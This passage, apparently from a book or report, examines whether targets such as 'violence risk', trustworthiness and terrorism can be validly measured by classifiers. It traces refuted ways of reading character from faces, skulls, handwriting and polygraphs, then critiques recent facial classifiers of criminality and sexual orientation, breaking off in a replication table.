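Detectives with a body and five equally likely suspects start with odds of 1 to 4 for each. If one suspect asked the question and no other evidence separates them, the odds for that suspect become 250 to 1, a probability of about 99.6%. A company that starts with one poisoner per million users ends with odds of about 1 to 1,000, so roughly 999 of every 1,000 people who ask the question are harmless. At trial, the question would also make it hard for a carer who had asked it to maintain that the danger never occurred to her.

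Courts are cautious about inferring intent when no harm has occurred. Under the Model Penal Code, someone preparing a crime is guilty of attempting it only after taking a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the criminal purpose. If someone planned to kill a man with insulin, buying the insulin and copying his door key might qualify, but a chat transcript usually won't show either. Even when the words themselves are the alleged crime, US prosecutors must prove more than what was said. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required them to show that a person who made a threat was at least reckless about how others would take it.

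Developers therefore need to distinguish the purpose of a request from the user's plan. The purpose is what the user wants the answer for. A reviewer can sometimes infer it from the conversation, for example when the user has already shared six chapters of a crime novel, although users can lie about being novelists. A plan is a settled course of action, usually with a victim, a method and a time, and most of the evidence for it lies outside the chat. The purpose of a request can also differ from the user's plan. A teenager may ask for a bomb recipe to shock his friends and have no plan to use it, while a man with a detailed plan may ask only for a bus timetable.

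Sometimes there is no plan to detect. A man who types "I could kill him" after an argument may not have decided anything, and may never decide. A classifier score of 0.7 for violent intent doesn't show that he is 70% likely to have already made a hidden decision. If the developers mean that 70% of such people later form a plan, they are predicting a future state of mind, and they need data on what those people went on to do.

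Definitions can also avoid the problem by changing the target. The US statute on international terrorism covers certain violent acts that "appear to be intended" to intimidate or coerce civilians. Observers can judge how an act appears, so this target can be workable as long as nobody later reports it as the person's actual intention.

### Trustworthiness

Trustworthiness may depend on who is trusting whom, and with what, though it seems the best candidate for a trait because people often simply call a friend trustworthy. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) analyses trust as a three-place relation in which one person trusts another with something they value. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if they meant well, because the parents trusted them with the child, not the decorating. On the account in Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002),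 I trust you because you value our relationship and therefore have an interest in taking my interests seriously. A shopkeeper might then be trustworthy towards a regular customer but cheat a tourist. Similarly, a user might deserve a platform's trust only while they value keeping their account.

Some philosophers treat trustworthiness as a trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Nancy Potter's idea of "full trustworthiness", a virtue that disposes someone to be trustworthy towards everybody. Karen Jones objects that two people may count on the same person to do incompatible things. Being trustworthy to one then requires being untrustworthy to the other, which would be odd if untrustworthiness were a vice. Jones also doubts three-place analyses (A trusts B to do X), which, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Trust*, fail to account for a basic kind of trust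 that terror often undermines. Even if Potter is right, the evidence for such a virtue would have to come from many relationships, and a platform usually observes only one.

Philosophers also disagree about whether trustworthiness requires a particular motive, which affects what data a developer would need. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed. On this view, a long record of reliable behaviour doesn't establish trustworthiness, because habit or fear could produce the same record. Katherine Hawley, also covered in the encyclopedia, thinks people are trustworthy if they act in line with their commitments, whatever their motive. If Hawley is right, a record of kept and broken commitments comes close to measuring trustworthiness in that respect.

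Opinion is a poor substitute for such a record. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill mentions a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. The poll measured trust, and people often trust the wrong person, as Bernard Madoff's investors did. The same applies to ratings of how trustworthy strangers look in photographs, so a model trained on them learns to predict whom people trust rather than who is trustworthy.

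O'Neill adds that untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, since nobody falls for an obvious fraud. A competent fraudster will therefore try to imitate the cues that raters rely on. Single acts also don't show whether a person is trustworthy in general, but people seldom need to know that. In O'Neill's example, they need to know whether one driver's promise to pay for the damage to another's car is reliable. Similarly, a lender can check whether a borrower repaid a particular loan on time. The answer is useful to other lenders, but it is weak evidence about whether the borrower would keep a friend's secret.

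### The case of "terrorist"

Governments have built classifiers for terrorism, a target that combines all these difficulties. *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis* (Yee, 2025) finds three problems with models that identify terrorists or forecast attacks. The first is construct legitimacy, or whether the construct is justified at all. Yee doubts that terrorism is a single phenomenon. A review of more than 100 definitions found that they had at most violence in common. Many researchers use the Global Terrorism Database's definition, which covers only non-state actors, although the word first referred to Robespierre's government. A 2014 Saudi law included anyone who called for atheism. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, state actors killed civilians in nearly twice as many cases as non-state actors did, so a model's results there depend heavily on whether the definition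 includes states.

Yee's second problem is criterion validity, by which Yee means agreement with other accepted measures. This is closer to what Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. The main example is weak because it contrasts two models that predict different things, so their results don't conflict. One reportedly predicts the type of weapon used in an attack with 95% accuracy, while the other is concerned with where attacks happen and had a false positive rate that reached 21%. A better point is that nobody knows who committed nearly half of the attacks in the database between 2002 and 2019. A model of what terrorists are like can learn only from the attackers who were identified, and they may differ from those who weren't.

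The remaining problem is construct validity, and Yee stresses that the meaning of a construct can change over time. A model trained on how the French used the word "terrorism" in the 1790s would flag violent governments and miss most of what people now call terrorism. Definitions can also drift over shorter periods. When they do, a failed forecast may mean either that the model was wrong or that the word's meaning has changed.

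The US National Security Agency's SKYNET program analysed phone records for signs of terrorist activity and, according to leaked slides, had a false positive rate of 0.18%. Yee also cites a report that the agency tracked 55 million phones in Pakistan. If every phone belonged to an innocent person, that rate would produce about 99,000 false alarms. Yee attributes the danger to a high base rate but surely meant a low one, because false alarms far outnumber true ones when real cases are rare.

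Despite these criticisms, Yee concludes that governments may use machine learning, at most, to find particular people they already consider terrorists, for instance by recognising a face or a voice. They should not use it to pick unknown members out of a general class or to forecast attacks. Classifying Osama bin Laden as a terrorist, for example, did not require a general theory of terrorism. In effect, Yee leaves the contested judgement of who is a terrorist to people and uses the machine only to identify individuals, a task with a right answer.

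In arguing for this conclusion, Yee writes that if people struggle to make judgements about terrorism that experts agree on, there is "little hope for automating such procedures in machine code". That doesn't follow without knowing why the experts disagree. If they share a definition but make random mistakes in applying it, a model trained on their pooled verdicts could be more accurate than any one of them. If they disagree because the case file lacks the facts needed to decide, a model that reads the same file can't supply them, and Yee is right. If they hold different definitions, a model may be able to apply any one of them consistently, but that won't show which definition of "terrorist" is correct.

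Developers can train a classifier on labels from people who never agreed what they were labelling, and it will still return a score to three decimal places. Yee's further claim that automation requires precise definitions describes a safeguard that exists only when a programmer has to write explicit rules.

A defender of such classifiers can argue that a construct may have several legitimate definitions. Yee accepts this for measures of democracy and well-being, where definitions can serve different purposes and reflect different values, and allows that an agency might use its own definition of terrorism for its own work. Problems arise when agencies with different definitions act on each other's results. A chatbot company creates a similar problem if it sends a "violence risk" score to the police, because an officer will probably understand the term differently than the company does.

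Researchers who count terrorist attacks have to choose openly which incidents to include and how to code them. In *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism*, Byman and McCabe (2025) urge colleagues to recognise the ambiguities in those choices. Their own report had found that left-wing incidents in the United States rose in the first half of 2025, from a low starting point, while right-wing ones fell sharply. Dell and Rambachan (2026) note in *Construct Validity* that AI can make it cheaper to generate alternative measures of one concept. A developer could, for example, score the same 1,000 accounts under three definitions of violence risk. The choice of definition has little practical effect on those accounts if all three pick out nearly the same people, but if they pick out different people, whoever chooses the definition is deciding whom to flag.

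### Age, a target with an answer

A company that wants to protect minors may train a model to estimate users' ages from their chats. The model may make bad mistakes, such as taking a schoolteacher for a pupil because both write about homework. But a person's age can be calculated from their date of birth, so the company can test the model on volunteers with reliable documents and find out how often it is wrong, by how many years, and for which groups. These volunteers may not be typical of other users. A 34-year-old woman whom the model takes for a child can also prove the error by showing her passport.

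A user can't prove with any document that he isn't dangerous. He can show that he has never attacked anyone, but a reviewer can reply that he might do so tomorrow. The company can't recruit a sample of people whose true dangerousness it already knows. It can only observe what people do later, and one peaceful year doesn't refute a forecast that someone has a 3% chance of attacking another person.

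Even a target that can be checked may be the wrong one to measure. If the company wants to know who is mature enough for a frank conversation about sex or suicide, age is only a proxy, because some 16-year-olds are more mature than some 25-year-olds. Many laws use age limits anyway, partly because everyone can check them. A company that does the same should say that it is estimating age and defend the age limit as a policy.

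### People who change when others classify them

Some classifications can change the people they describe, though mistaking a woman for a child doesn't change her age. Hacking (2007), in *Kinds of People*, calls this the looping effect: classifying people affects them, and the changes in them then alter the classification. Scientists who study such people are therefore studying something that keeps changing. A mild example comes from the Persian Empire, whose subject peoples brought the king their finest crafts as tribute. According to the traditional account, craftsmen tried to bring better work every year, which changed both what was true of their people and what others believed about them.

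Hacking's framework for such cases has five parts, and the fictitious company has all of them. They are a classification ("violence risk"), the people in it (flagged users), the institutions that use it (a moderation team that can ban those users), the supposed knowledge about those people (beliefs about how violent people write), and the experts who have that knowledge (reviewers who apply those beliefs).

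Users might respond to the score in ways that make it less valid. If they learn that violent jokes lead to bans, many will stop making them, and those who plan violence will have the most reason to be careful. The old signs of danger then disappear even though the danger remains. A ban can also change how dangerous someone is, and not only by preventing an attack. A lonely young man who loses his account may come to see himself as the violent person the company takes him for, and data from before the ban then no longer describe him. Users can react in these ways even if the company never tells them their scores, because they will notice how it treats them.

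Hacking supports the idea of looping with historical studies, on subjects such as multiple personality, and expects no two cases to follow the same course. The studies give a developer reason to look for looping but don't estimate how large it will be. Measurement is still possible when looping occurs, just as laboratories can cope with bacteria that change in response to antibiotics by testing new samples. The philosopher Rachel Cooper, in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds* (2004), disputed the idea that kinds of people differ fundamentally from natural kinds. Hacking replied that neither class was clear enough for anyone to say whether they differed, and stopped using the term "human kinds". Whoever is right, a developer has to keep checking the score against new cases.

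### Questions to ask before gathering data

Developers can put the following questions to a proposed target while it is still only a phrase in a planning document:

1. What exactly would happen, to whom, by when and under what conditions? A target such as "dangerous" needs all of these details before anyone can be right or wrong about it.
2. Does the target describe a request, or a plan that a person has? If it is a plan, which of the available data could show that the plan exists?
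3. Trustworthy towards whom, and with what? If the honest answer is "repays this lender", the score should have that name.
4. What observation would settle a single case, and could the person concerned produce it? If no observation would, can the developers at least test the forecasts on groups?
5. Who would reject this definition, and would their definition pick out different people?
6. Can the developers describe two people who would produce the same data but differ in the quality? The novelist and the poisoner are such a pair. If pairs like this are common, more data of the same kind won't separate them.
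7. How soon does an answer go out of date, and how will people behave once they notice the consequences of a score?
8. What finding would persuade the developers to give the target up?

"Violence risk" fails several of these questions. The company could replace it with a narrower target: whether, within the past seven days, the user has identified a particular person and stated an intention to injure them, in words a reviewer can quote. Reviewers can check this against the transcript, the user can dispute it, and a police officer receiving the report can see what it is based on. The new target would miss the former husband if he never mentioned his wife to the chatbot, and it would include some people who would never carry out what they wrote. The company should therefore call it "stated threats", and would still need evidence about what happens after such threats before using them to predict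 violence.

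## How earlier methods of reading character were tested and refuted

A clear definition can rule out a bad target before anyone gathers data, but vaguely defined ones have often stayed in use for decades because they seemed to work. People once claimed to read character from faces, skulls, handwriting and pulse rates, and many educated customers believed them. Some of these methods failed their first proper test, while others had mixed results. Developers can learn from this history which tests expose a false construct.

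### Faces and skulls

Johann Kaspar Lavater, a Swiss pastor, made physiognomy fashionable in the 1770s with a large illustrated work on judging people by their features. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) quotes a 1778 definition by Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, a German physicist and Lavater's sharpest critic. He defined physiognomy as the ability to tell the constitution of someone's mind and heart from the form of the body, chiefly the face, "exclusive of all temporary signs of emotions". Lavater claimed, for example, to see from a man's profile that he was prone to anger, which is different from seeing from a scowl that he is angry now.

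Lavater's physiognomy probably seemed to work because people form impressions of faces quickly and tend to agree about them, and because Lavater often knew whose portrait he was interpreting. Lichtenberg objected that illness, accident and climate also shape a face, so a feature can't be traced back to character. He also wrote a parody that read character from pigs' tails and students' pigtails. In his notebooks he remarked that if physiognomy became what Lavater hoped, people would hang children before the children had committed the crimes that deserved hanging.

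These were arguments, and nobody measured how often Lavater was right, which may be one reason physiognomy keeps coming back. Goldenfein (2019), in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, observes that no stable, accepted theory of physiognomy ever emerged, and that this lets the experiments continue, now with machine learning. A failed experiment doesn't count against the next one if no shared theory connects them.

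Franz Joseph Gall, a German physician, did have a theory, which he began developing in 1796 and which became known as phrenology. It had four steps:

1. The mind consists of separate faculties, such as memory for words or a tendency to steal.
2. Each faculty has its own organ in the brain.
3. The stronger the faculty, the larger the organ.
4. The skull follows the shape of the brain, so its bumps show which faculties are strong.

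Gall gathered evidence by finding people with extreme qualities, many of them in prisons and asylums, and feeling their heads for a shared feature. He was likely to find one, because every head has many bumps and he already knew each person's reputation.

In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens tested the second step by removing parts of the brains of pigeons and other animals. Gall had placed the sexual instinct in the cerebellum, at the back of the skull, but animals lost coordination of their movements when Flourens removed it. When he cut away the cerebral hemispheres slice by slice, perception and will faded together rather than one at a time. The experiments were a fair test because they could have supported Gall. Phrenology still became popular in the 1830s and 1840s, especially in the United States, where, as Sublime recounts, the physician Charles Caldwell used it to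 defend slavery.

Flourens also told a story about Gall's collaborator Johann Spurzheim, who wanted to see the preserved brain of the mathematician Laplace. Its owner, the physiologist François Magendie, showed him the brain of a mentally disabled man instead, and Spurzheim admired it as if it were Laplace's. The story is weak evidence, because Flourens disliked phrenology and it describes a single incident. But Magendie's trick, which required only a false label, was a negative control, a check on a case where a valid measure should find nothing.

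### Galton's average convict

In 1877 Francis Galton, the founder of British eugenics, used photography to look for a face typical of criminals. He made what was in effect an average face by exposing a single photographic plate to many convicts' portraits in turn, each for a fraction of the usual time. Features the men shared built up on the plate, while features peculiar to one man left only a faint blur.

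Galton expected the composite portraits to show what criminals had in common. Goldenfein describes how the likeness Galton thought he had seen in the separate portraits disappeared instead, and the composites looked like ordinary people. Galton reported this, although it went against his hypothesis.

However, a composite can only show whether a group has a typical look. If half the convicts had unusually large ears and half unusually small ones, their composite would have normal ears. Cesare Lombroso, the best-known believer in a criminal type, treated any marked departure from the average as an anomaly, so Galton's composites were not evidence against his theory.

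### Lombroso's born criminal and Goring's convicts

In *Criminal Man* (1876), Lombroso, an Italian army doctor, argued that many criminals were born criminal and were throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution. An expert could supposedly recognise them by "stigmata", such as particular shapes of the skull or face. Criminals were easy to study because medical schools received most of their bodies for dissection, according to FutureLearn. Lombroso's comparisons with law-abiding people were fewer and more haphazard.

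Charles Goring, a medical officer in English prisons, spent 12 years on a better comparison and published it in 1913 as *The English Convict*. He worked with other prison doctors and the statistician Karl Pearson's laboratory to collect data on 96 traits in more than 3,000 convicts, according to *Pioneers in Criminology XIV* (Driver, 1957). Another early account, *Dr. Goring on the Lombroso Theory*, gives the number as 4,000. Goring objected that Lombroso had relied on his eyes instead of measuring instruments. To show how badly eyes can mislead, he compared a composite of 30 imaginative portraits of criminals with a composite of 30 photographs of real ones, and the two looked very different.

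Goring first compared convicts with each other. If stigmata marked a criminal nature, burglars should differ physically from fraudsters, and men with many convictions should have more of the signs than men with few. He examined 37 physical traits, and only six correlated above .15 with the type of crime. The average correlation was .107, and chance alone would have produced about .075. Chance doesn't give zero here, presumably because coefficients calculated across several categories of crime can't be negative. He also compared head circumference, the distance between the eyes and some other measurements with how often and how long the men had been imprisoned, and found no relation to either.

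Goring then compared convicts with other people, including students at Oxford and Cambridge, London professors, German army recruits, patients in Scottish asylums and British Royal Engineers. He looked at head shape, hair and eye colour, hearing, noses and left-handedness, and the only significant difference he found was that the convicts' heads were slightly smaller than the Engineers'. The 1913 newspaper article *English Convict* quotes his conclusion that "no evidence has emerged" confirming a physical criminal type.

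The one way convicts differed from the general population was that all except fraudsters were shorter and lighter, even when Goring compared men of the same social class and occupation. Goring thought selection explained this, partly because a weak man is less likely to escape arrest, though a follower of Lombroso could have taken it for a stigma. He pointed out that policemen are taller than other citizens because police forces turn short men away, and nobody concludes that height makes people law-abiding.

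Driver warns that Goring's study is a weaker refutation than its reputation suggests. Few of its comparisons involved non-convicts, and those non-convicts came from parts of society that produce few convicts and had been measured by other people using different techniques. Critics also complained that Goring's statistical corrections could have removed real differences. These faults would be serious in a study meant to detect small effects. But Lombroso claimed that an expert could recognise a born criminal by looking, and differences that large should have shown up even in a rough comparison.

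Goring's own theory had similar problems to Lombroso's. He proposed a "criminal diathesis", an inborn tendency that everyone has to some degree. He couldn't measure it directly, so he used how often and how long a man had been in prison as a proxy label, although imprisonment also depends on police, judges and luck. He reported a correlation of about .66 between criminality and low intelligence, but prison doctors who knew the men were convicts had judged their intelligence by impression, sorting them into four grades from "intelligent" to "imbecilic". When some serious offenders turned out to be neither weak nor unintelligent, Goring added "moral defectiveness" as a further inborn cause. He tested his own theory much less strictly than Lombroso's, which his careful measurements had undermined, yet he relied on it to recommend regulating the reproduction of people with epilepsy, insanity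 and "feeble-mindedness".

### Handwriting

Graphologists claim to read personality from the slant, size and pressure of handwriting, and employers have paid them to assess applicants. Clients often find the results convincing, but the psychologist Bertram Forer showed in the late 1940s that this is weak evidence that the results are accurate. He gave 39 students the same personality sketch, telling each of them that it was an individual one, and they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5 on average.

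In 1986 the psychologist Gershon Ben-Shakhar and colleagues published two better tests. In one, graphologists rated bank employees after studying autobiographies the employees had written by hand. Their ratings agreed modestly with those of the employees' supervisors, but a clinical psychologist who knew no graphology did about as well by reading the same pages. The graphologists' apparent criterion validity could therefore have come entirely from what the employees wrote about themselves. In the other study, graphologists tried to identify which of eight professions each of 40 successful people practiced, and did not do significantly better than chance.

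Efrat Neter and Ben-Shakhar combined 17 studies three years later. Graphologists again did no better than people without their training, and their assessments had almost no validity when the text was neutral. Without these two comparisons, a researcher would have found only that graphologists' ratings correlated positively with job performance, and might have wrongly credited the handwriting.

### The polygraph

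The polygraph is a harder case because its results have some relation to lying. It records responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. In the common comparison-question test, the examiner mixes relevant questions ("Did you take the file?") with comparison questions about general misdeeds ("Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?"). The theory is that a guilty person will react more strongly to the relevant questions, and an innocent person to the comparison questions.

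The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined 194 studies and found only 57 good enough to use for estimating accuracy. It measured accuracy with an index that can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truth-teller, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, which covered 3,099 examinations, and 0.89 across seven sets from real investigations. At thresholds that failed about 10% of truthful people, the tests caught anywhere from 43% to 100% of liars.

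The National Research Council accepted that polygraph tests about specific incidents can tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" in people who haven't trained to beat them. But it considered even the accuracy figures from field studies too high, partly because many researchers counted a suspect as guilty only if there was a confession. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take a polygraph test and 60 fail. Examiners press those 60 to confess, and 30 do. Nobody presses the 40 who passed, and none of them confess. A researcher who studies only the suspects who confessed will find that all 30 failed the test, and will report that it catches 100% of liars when it really catches 60%. If the examiners had instead tossed a coin for each suspect and pressed only those who got heads, the researcher would have reported that the coin catches 100% of liars.

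Examiners can also raise a polygraph test's apparent accuracy without meaning to. They usually know something about the evidence against a suspect, which may affect how they conduct the test. The National Research Council described an experiment that would separate the machine's contribution from the examiner's. Some examinees would take a normal test, while for others the examiner would unknowingly see a different person's tracings. If examiners did equally well with the wrong person's tracings, the physiological data would be adding nothing to the test's accuracy. The reviewers found no field experiments of any kind in the literature on polygraph validity.

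The main theoretical problem is that the responses a polygraph measures are "not uniquely related to deception". Fear of being judged a liar affects them, and truthful people can feel that fear. There was evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups, or whom others believe guilty, may react as liars are expected to. People can also deliberately change all of these responses. The National Research Council found no serious attempt at construct validation. The polygraph can therefore have some criterion validity for lies about a theft in a laboratory and still not measure lying.

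This makes it risky to apply the results to other uses. Employers who screen staff have no specific incident to ask about, so they ask questions such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Two employees who have committed the same small breach may disagree about whether "no" is a lie. No agency the reviewers examined had clear, stable criteria for judging the answers. Screening job applicants also requires assuming, for example, that lying about past drug use predicts spying, and the reviewers found no explicit theory to support this kind of assumption. Spies are also very rare among federal employees, and the reviewers concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening.

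*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the research since 2003. It found that the quality of the research had changed little and that the conclusions of the council's 2003 report still stood. It also found that supporters of the technique had misrepresented that report, and that some had cited it as evidence for an accuracy of at least 90%.

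In 2024 Canada's intelligence watchdog, NSIRA, published its *Review of the Communications Security Establishment’s Use of the Polygraph*, which was mainly about privacy and legal rights. It found that the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), an intelligence agency, overstated the polygraph's validity to examinees and in practice let the result decide who received a security clearance. CSE rejected both findings, replying that the polygraph is a small part of its screening and that it tells examinees that errors occur. The Treasury Board, which sets the screening standard, defended the polygraph's "proven record of uncovering adverse information". The polygraph may well uncover such information, because frightened people admit things, but the National Research Council had found no evidence that a working polygraph produces more admissions than an inert machine that examinees believe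 in.

The Pentagon is seeking $30.3 million for an AI lie detector to vet its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*). *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) describes declassified slides about tools that estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. After reporters asked questions, officials said that their current polygraph research uses no large language models and no analysis of voices or facial expressions, but they did not address the models for detecting "deceptive speech" patterns. Computers may well read a polygraph chart more consistently than people do, but no method of reading it can distinguish a frightened innocent person from a liar if both produce the same chart.

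### Recurring faults

The same four faults appear in several of these methods, and each could occur in the fictitious company's violence-risk score.

Gall and Lombroso studied people with the quality they were interested in much more closely than people without it. Suppose the company finds that 40 of 50 users who later attacked someone had asked its chatbot about weapons. If 38 of 50 similar users who attacked nobody had also asked, then asking about weapons barely distinguishes the two groups. The users being compared need to be similar, as Goring's professors show. If the company compares young men who play shooting games with retired teachers, it will find many differences that have nothing to do with violence.

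Samples may come from the same institution that applied the label. Prisons hold people whom the police caught and the courts convicted, and polygraph researchers studied suspects whom examiners had pressed into confessing. The company's test accounts have the same fault because its old filter for violent words selected them. Collecting more accounts the same way won't help, so the company needs some cases chosen without the old filter or the old verdicts.

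Believers in a method can also explain away every counterexample. Phrenologists who met a gentle man with a large organ of destructiveness could reply that another organ kept it in check. Lombroso's supporters argued that many stigmata were internal or microscopic and that only a competent anthropologist could find them. Goldenfein notes a modern version in papers that argue only computation can reach all the information in a face. The company's developers might say that a flagged user who never attacks anyone was deterred, or hasn't attacked yet, and that a reviewer who finds nothing worrying has missed a subtle pattern. Any of these explanations could be true in a particular case, but developers can keep them from excusing every failure by writing down before a test which results would count against the score.

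When examiners already know the answer, their judgments tend to match it. Prison doctors graded the intelligence of men they knew to be convicts, and polygraph examiners often know the evidence in the case. In the company, reviewers who see a score of 0.93 before opening an account will probably read it more suspiciously. If their verdicts then become the test data, the model's measured accuracy will rise because its scores influenced those verdicts. The company can easily hide the scores from reviewers. It can just as easily use a version of Magendie's trick, attaching high scores to some randomly chosen accounts and counting how many the reviewers confirm.

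### Why a bad pedigree isn't a refutation

Flourens was right to reject Gall's map of the brain, but he went too far in concluding that the cerebral hemispheres work as a single whole. In 1861 Paul Broca linked a loss of speech to damage in one part of the frontal lobe. Nine years later, Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig made dogs' limbs move by stimulating particular spots on the cortex. Neuroscientists do not accept Gall's list of faculties or his claims about bumps on the skull, but they now accept his general idea that different parts of the brain do different things, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss that idea because phrenologists held it.

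The data used by a discredited method can still be informative about something else. Unusually small, cramped handwriting is a recognised sign of Parkinson's disease, and doctors use facial features to help diagnose some genetic conditions. Researchers established these links by comparing patients with other people and confirming the diagnosis independently. A violence-risk score may likewise have similar aims to phrenology and still measure something, especially since users sometimes write down what they intend to do, which can't be learned from the shape of a skull. The similarity is a good reason to test the score, but only testing can show whether it is invalid.

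Tests of AI systems will often have to be more demanding than Goring's. He could dismiss the criminal type because physical traits had almost no relation to crime, but developers train a classifier until its scores relate strongly to its labels. The polygraph is a closer precedent because it also predicted the outcome better than chance. Its critics made progress by asking what else could produce the same responses and how researchers had decided who was lying.

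## Re-examinations of algorithms that read traits from faces

Since 2016, several research groups have revived claims like Lombroso's, reporting that software can detect criminality, sexual orientation or personality in photographs. They measured the software's accuracy on faces that were not in its training data. Critics mostly accept the accuracy figures but dispute what the software was detecting, because the groups it compared often differed in how their photographs were taken, chosen or collected.

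### Criminality from identity photographs

Wu and Zhang (2016) trained four kinds of classifier to tell criminals' faces from other people's, and later answered their critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair or visible scars, and cropped them to the face and upper neck. The best classifier, a neural network, classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly. Labeling every man a non-criminal would have been correct for about 61%, so the network had detected some difference between the two groups' photographs. The paper's abstract describes nearly half of the men as convicted criminals, but the criminal group contained 730 men (39%), and 330 of those were suspects whom the police had listed as wanted.

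A city police department supplied 400 of the criminals' portraits, and national and provincial police had published the rest. The 1,126 portraits of non-criminals came from the internet, mostly from the websites of organisations such as estate agents and law firms. A man posing for his law firm's website wants to look approachable to clients, but he has less reason to do so in an identity card photo. The network could have learned to tell website portraits from official ones.

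The measurements that best separated the groups fit this explanation. Criminals' upper lips were more curved, and the angle from the tip of their nose to the corners of their mouth was narrower. A slight smile flattens the lip and widens that angle, and some critics suggested that the classifiers had only detected smiling. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile in the typical non-criminal faces, only a more relaxed look. But a classifier can use a relaxed look just as well as a smile, and Wu and Zhang had not controlled for expression.

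The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. When they labelled the photographs at random and retrained the classifiers, accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence that the classifiers had not just memorised a small set of faces. But random labelling also spreads the website portraits evenly across both labels, so accuracy would have fallen to about 50% even if the classifiers had detected only where a photograph came from. In another test, the researchers added visible noise to the images to mask traces of particular cameras. The network's accuracy fell to about 77%, still well above guessing, but this kind of noise doesn't hide a relaxed expression.

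In their reply, Wu and Zhang conceded that taking convictions at face value had been "a serious oversight". They also had no data on social class, and expected the classifiers to do worse if someone controlled for it. About half of the non-criminals had university degrees. They opposed any practical use of the classifiers and gave a calculation to show why. If 0.36% of people are criminals, and the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else, then the share of flagged people who really are criminals (the positive predictive value) is:

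(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the 89% and 7% rates would hold for photographs from a single source. If the network was detecting the source, those rates would not hold, and even 4.4% is too high.

### How the design could produce the result

*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) objects that the labels in this study coincide completely with the sources of the photographs. Any difference between the sources, however slight, therefore also separates "criminals" from "non-criminals", and neural networks are good at finding such differences. The paper makes the same objection to a 2020 study by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy. Every "criminal" image in that study was a police mugshot that had been printed and then digitised, while every "non-criminal" image came from one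 of five research collections of photographs of live people. A mugshot also doesn't show that someone was convicted, because police take it at arrest. One of the study's authors told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed with the journal to retract it.

To show how easily this happens, they built a similar classifier. They labelled 1,721 mugshots as criminal and 1,721 ordinary photographs from a well-known research collection as non-criminal, then trained a simple classifier on 60% of the images. It classified 95.86% of the rest correctly. They then tested it on 689 photographs from a third collection, almost all of whose subjects had probably been law-abiding, and it classified 63% of them as criminals. A developer can run this check in an afternoon, but the papers they criticised had not included it.

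The experiment shows that a design like this can produce high accuracy without any information about criminality. It doesn't show that this happened in Wu and Zhang's study, because Bowyer and colleagues did not have those photographs. Wu and Zhang had also prepared their images more carefully than Hashemi and Hall, for instance by matching the overall brightness of every picture. Even so, their result can't count as evidence that criminals have distinctive faces while a difference between website photos and police photos explains it equally well.

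Bowyer and colleagues also argue that no classifier could identify criminals from their faces, even with perfect data. They imagine photographs of one person before he has thought of crime, while he is planning one, after he has committed it, during his sentence and after his release. Whoever labels the photographs has to decide which ones show a criminal. Labelling them all "criminal" requires believing that some people are born criminals, and starting the label at any later photograph requires believing that planning, committing or being convicted of a crime changes the face. What counts as a crime can also change while people's faces stay the same, as when American states legalised marijuana at different times.

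This is a strong argument against treating criminality as a quality of the face, but it doesn't rule out a correlation between faces and convictions. Poverty might affect both people's teeth and their chances of conviction, and juries might convict men with certain faces more readily. A classifier could use either pattern to predict convictions slightly better than chance without detecting a criminal nature.

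### Sexual orientation from dating profiles

Wang and Kosinski (2018) used a network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities to turn each face into a list of numbers. They then trained a simple model to predict from these numbers whether the person was gay or straight. The photographs came from online profiles of white Americans. The model scored .81 for men and .71 for women from one photograph, and .91 and .83 from five. Human judges scored .61 and .54. These figures use the same index as the polygraph studies, where .5 is chance, so .81 does not mean that the model classifies 81% of men correctly.

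A second model, which used only the positions of facial features and the outline of the face, also did well. Using the outline alone gave a score of .75 for men. People can't easily change the outline of their face by grooming, so Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that hormones in the womb affect both sexual orientation and face shape.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell proposed instead that differences in grooming, glasses and camera angle could explain the results. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women were more likely than gay women to wear eyeshadow, and that gay men and women were more likely than straight men to wear glasses. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions about such habits predicted women's orientation with a score of .70, almost as well as the face model did. Photographing a face from below also makes the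 chin look larger and the forehead smaller, so groups that tend to take selfies from different angles could appear to have different jaws.

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018) tested both accounts on 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. The people pictured came from many countries and several racial groups. The table gives the scores from one photograph per person.

| Information given to the model | Men | Women |
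|---|---|---|
| Whole face, through a deep network | .68 | .77 |
| Positions of facial features and outline | .62 | .72 |
| Face blurred to 25 blocks of colour | .63 | .72 |

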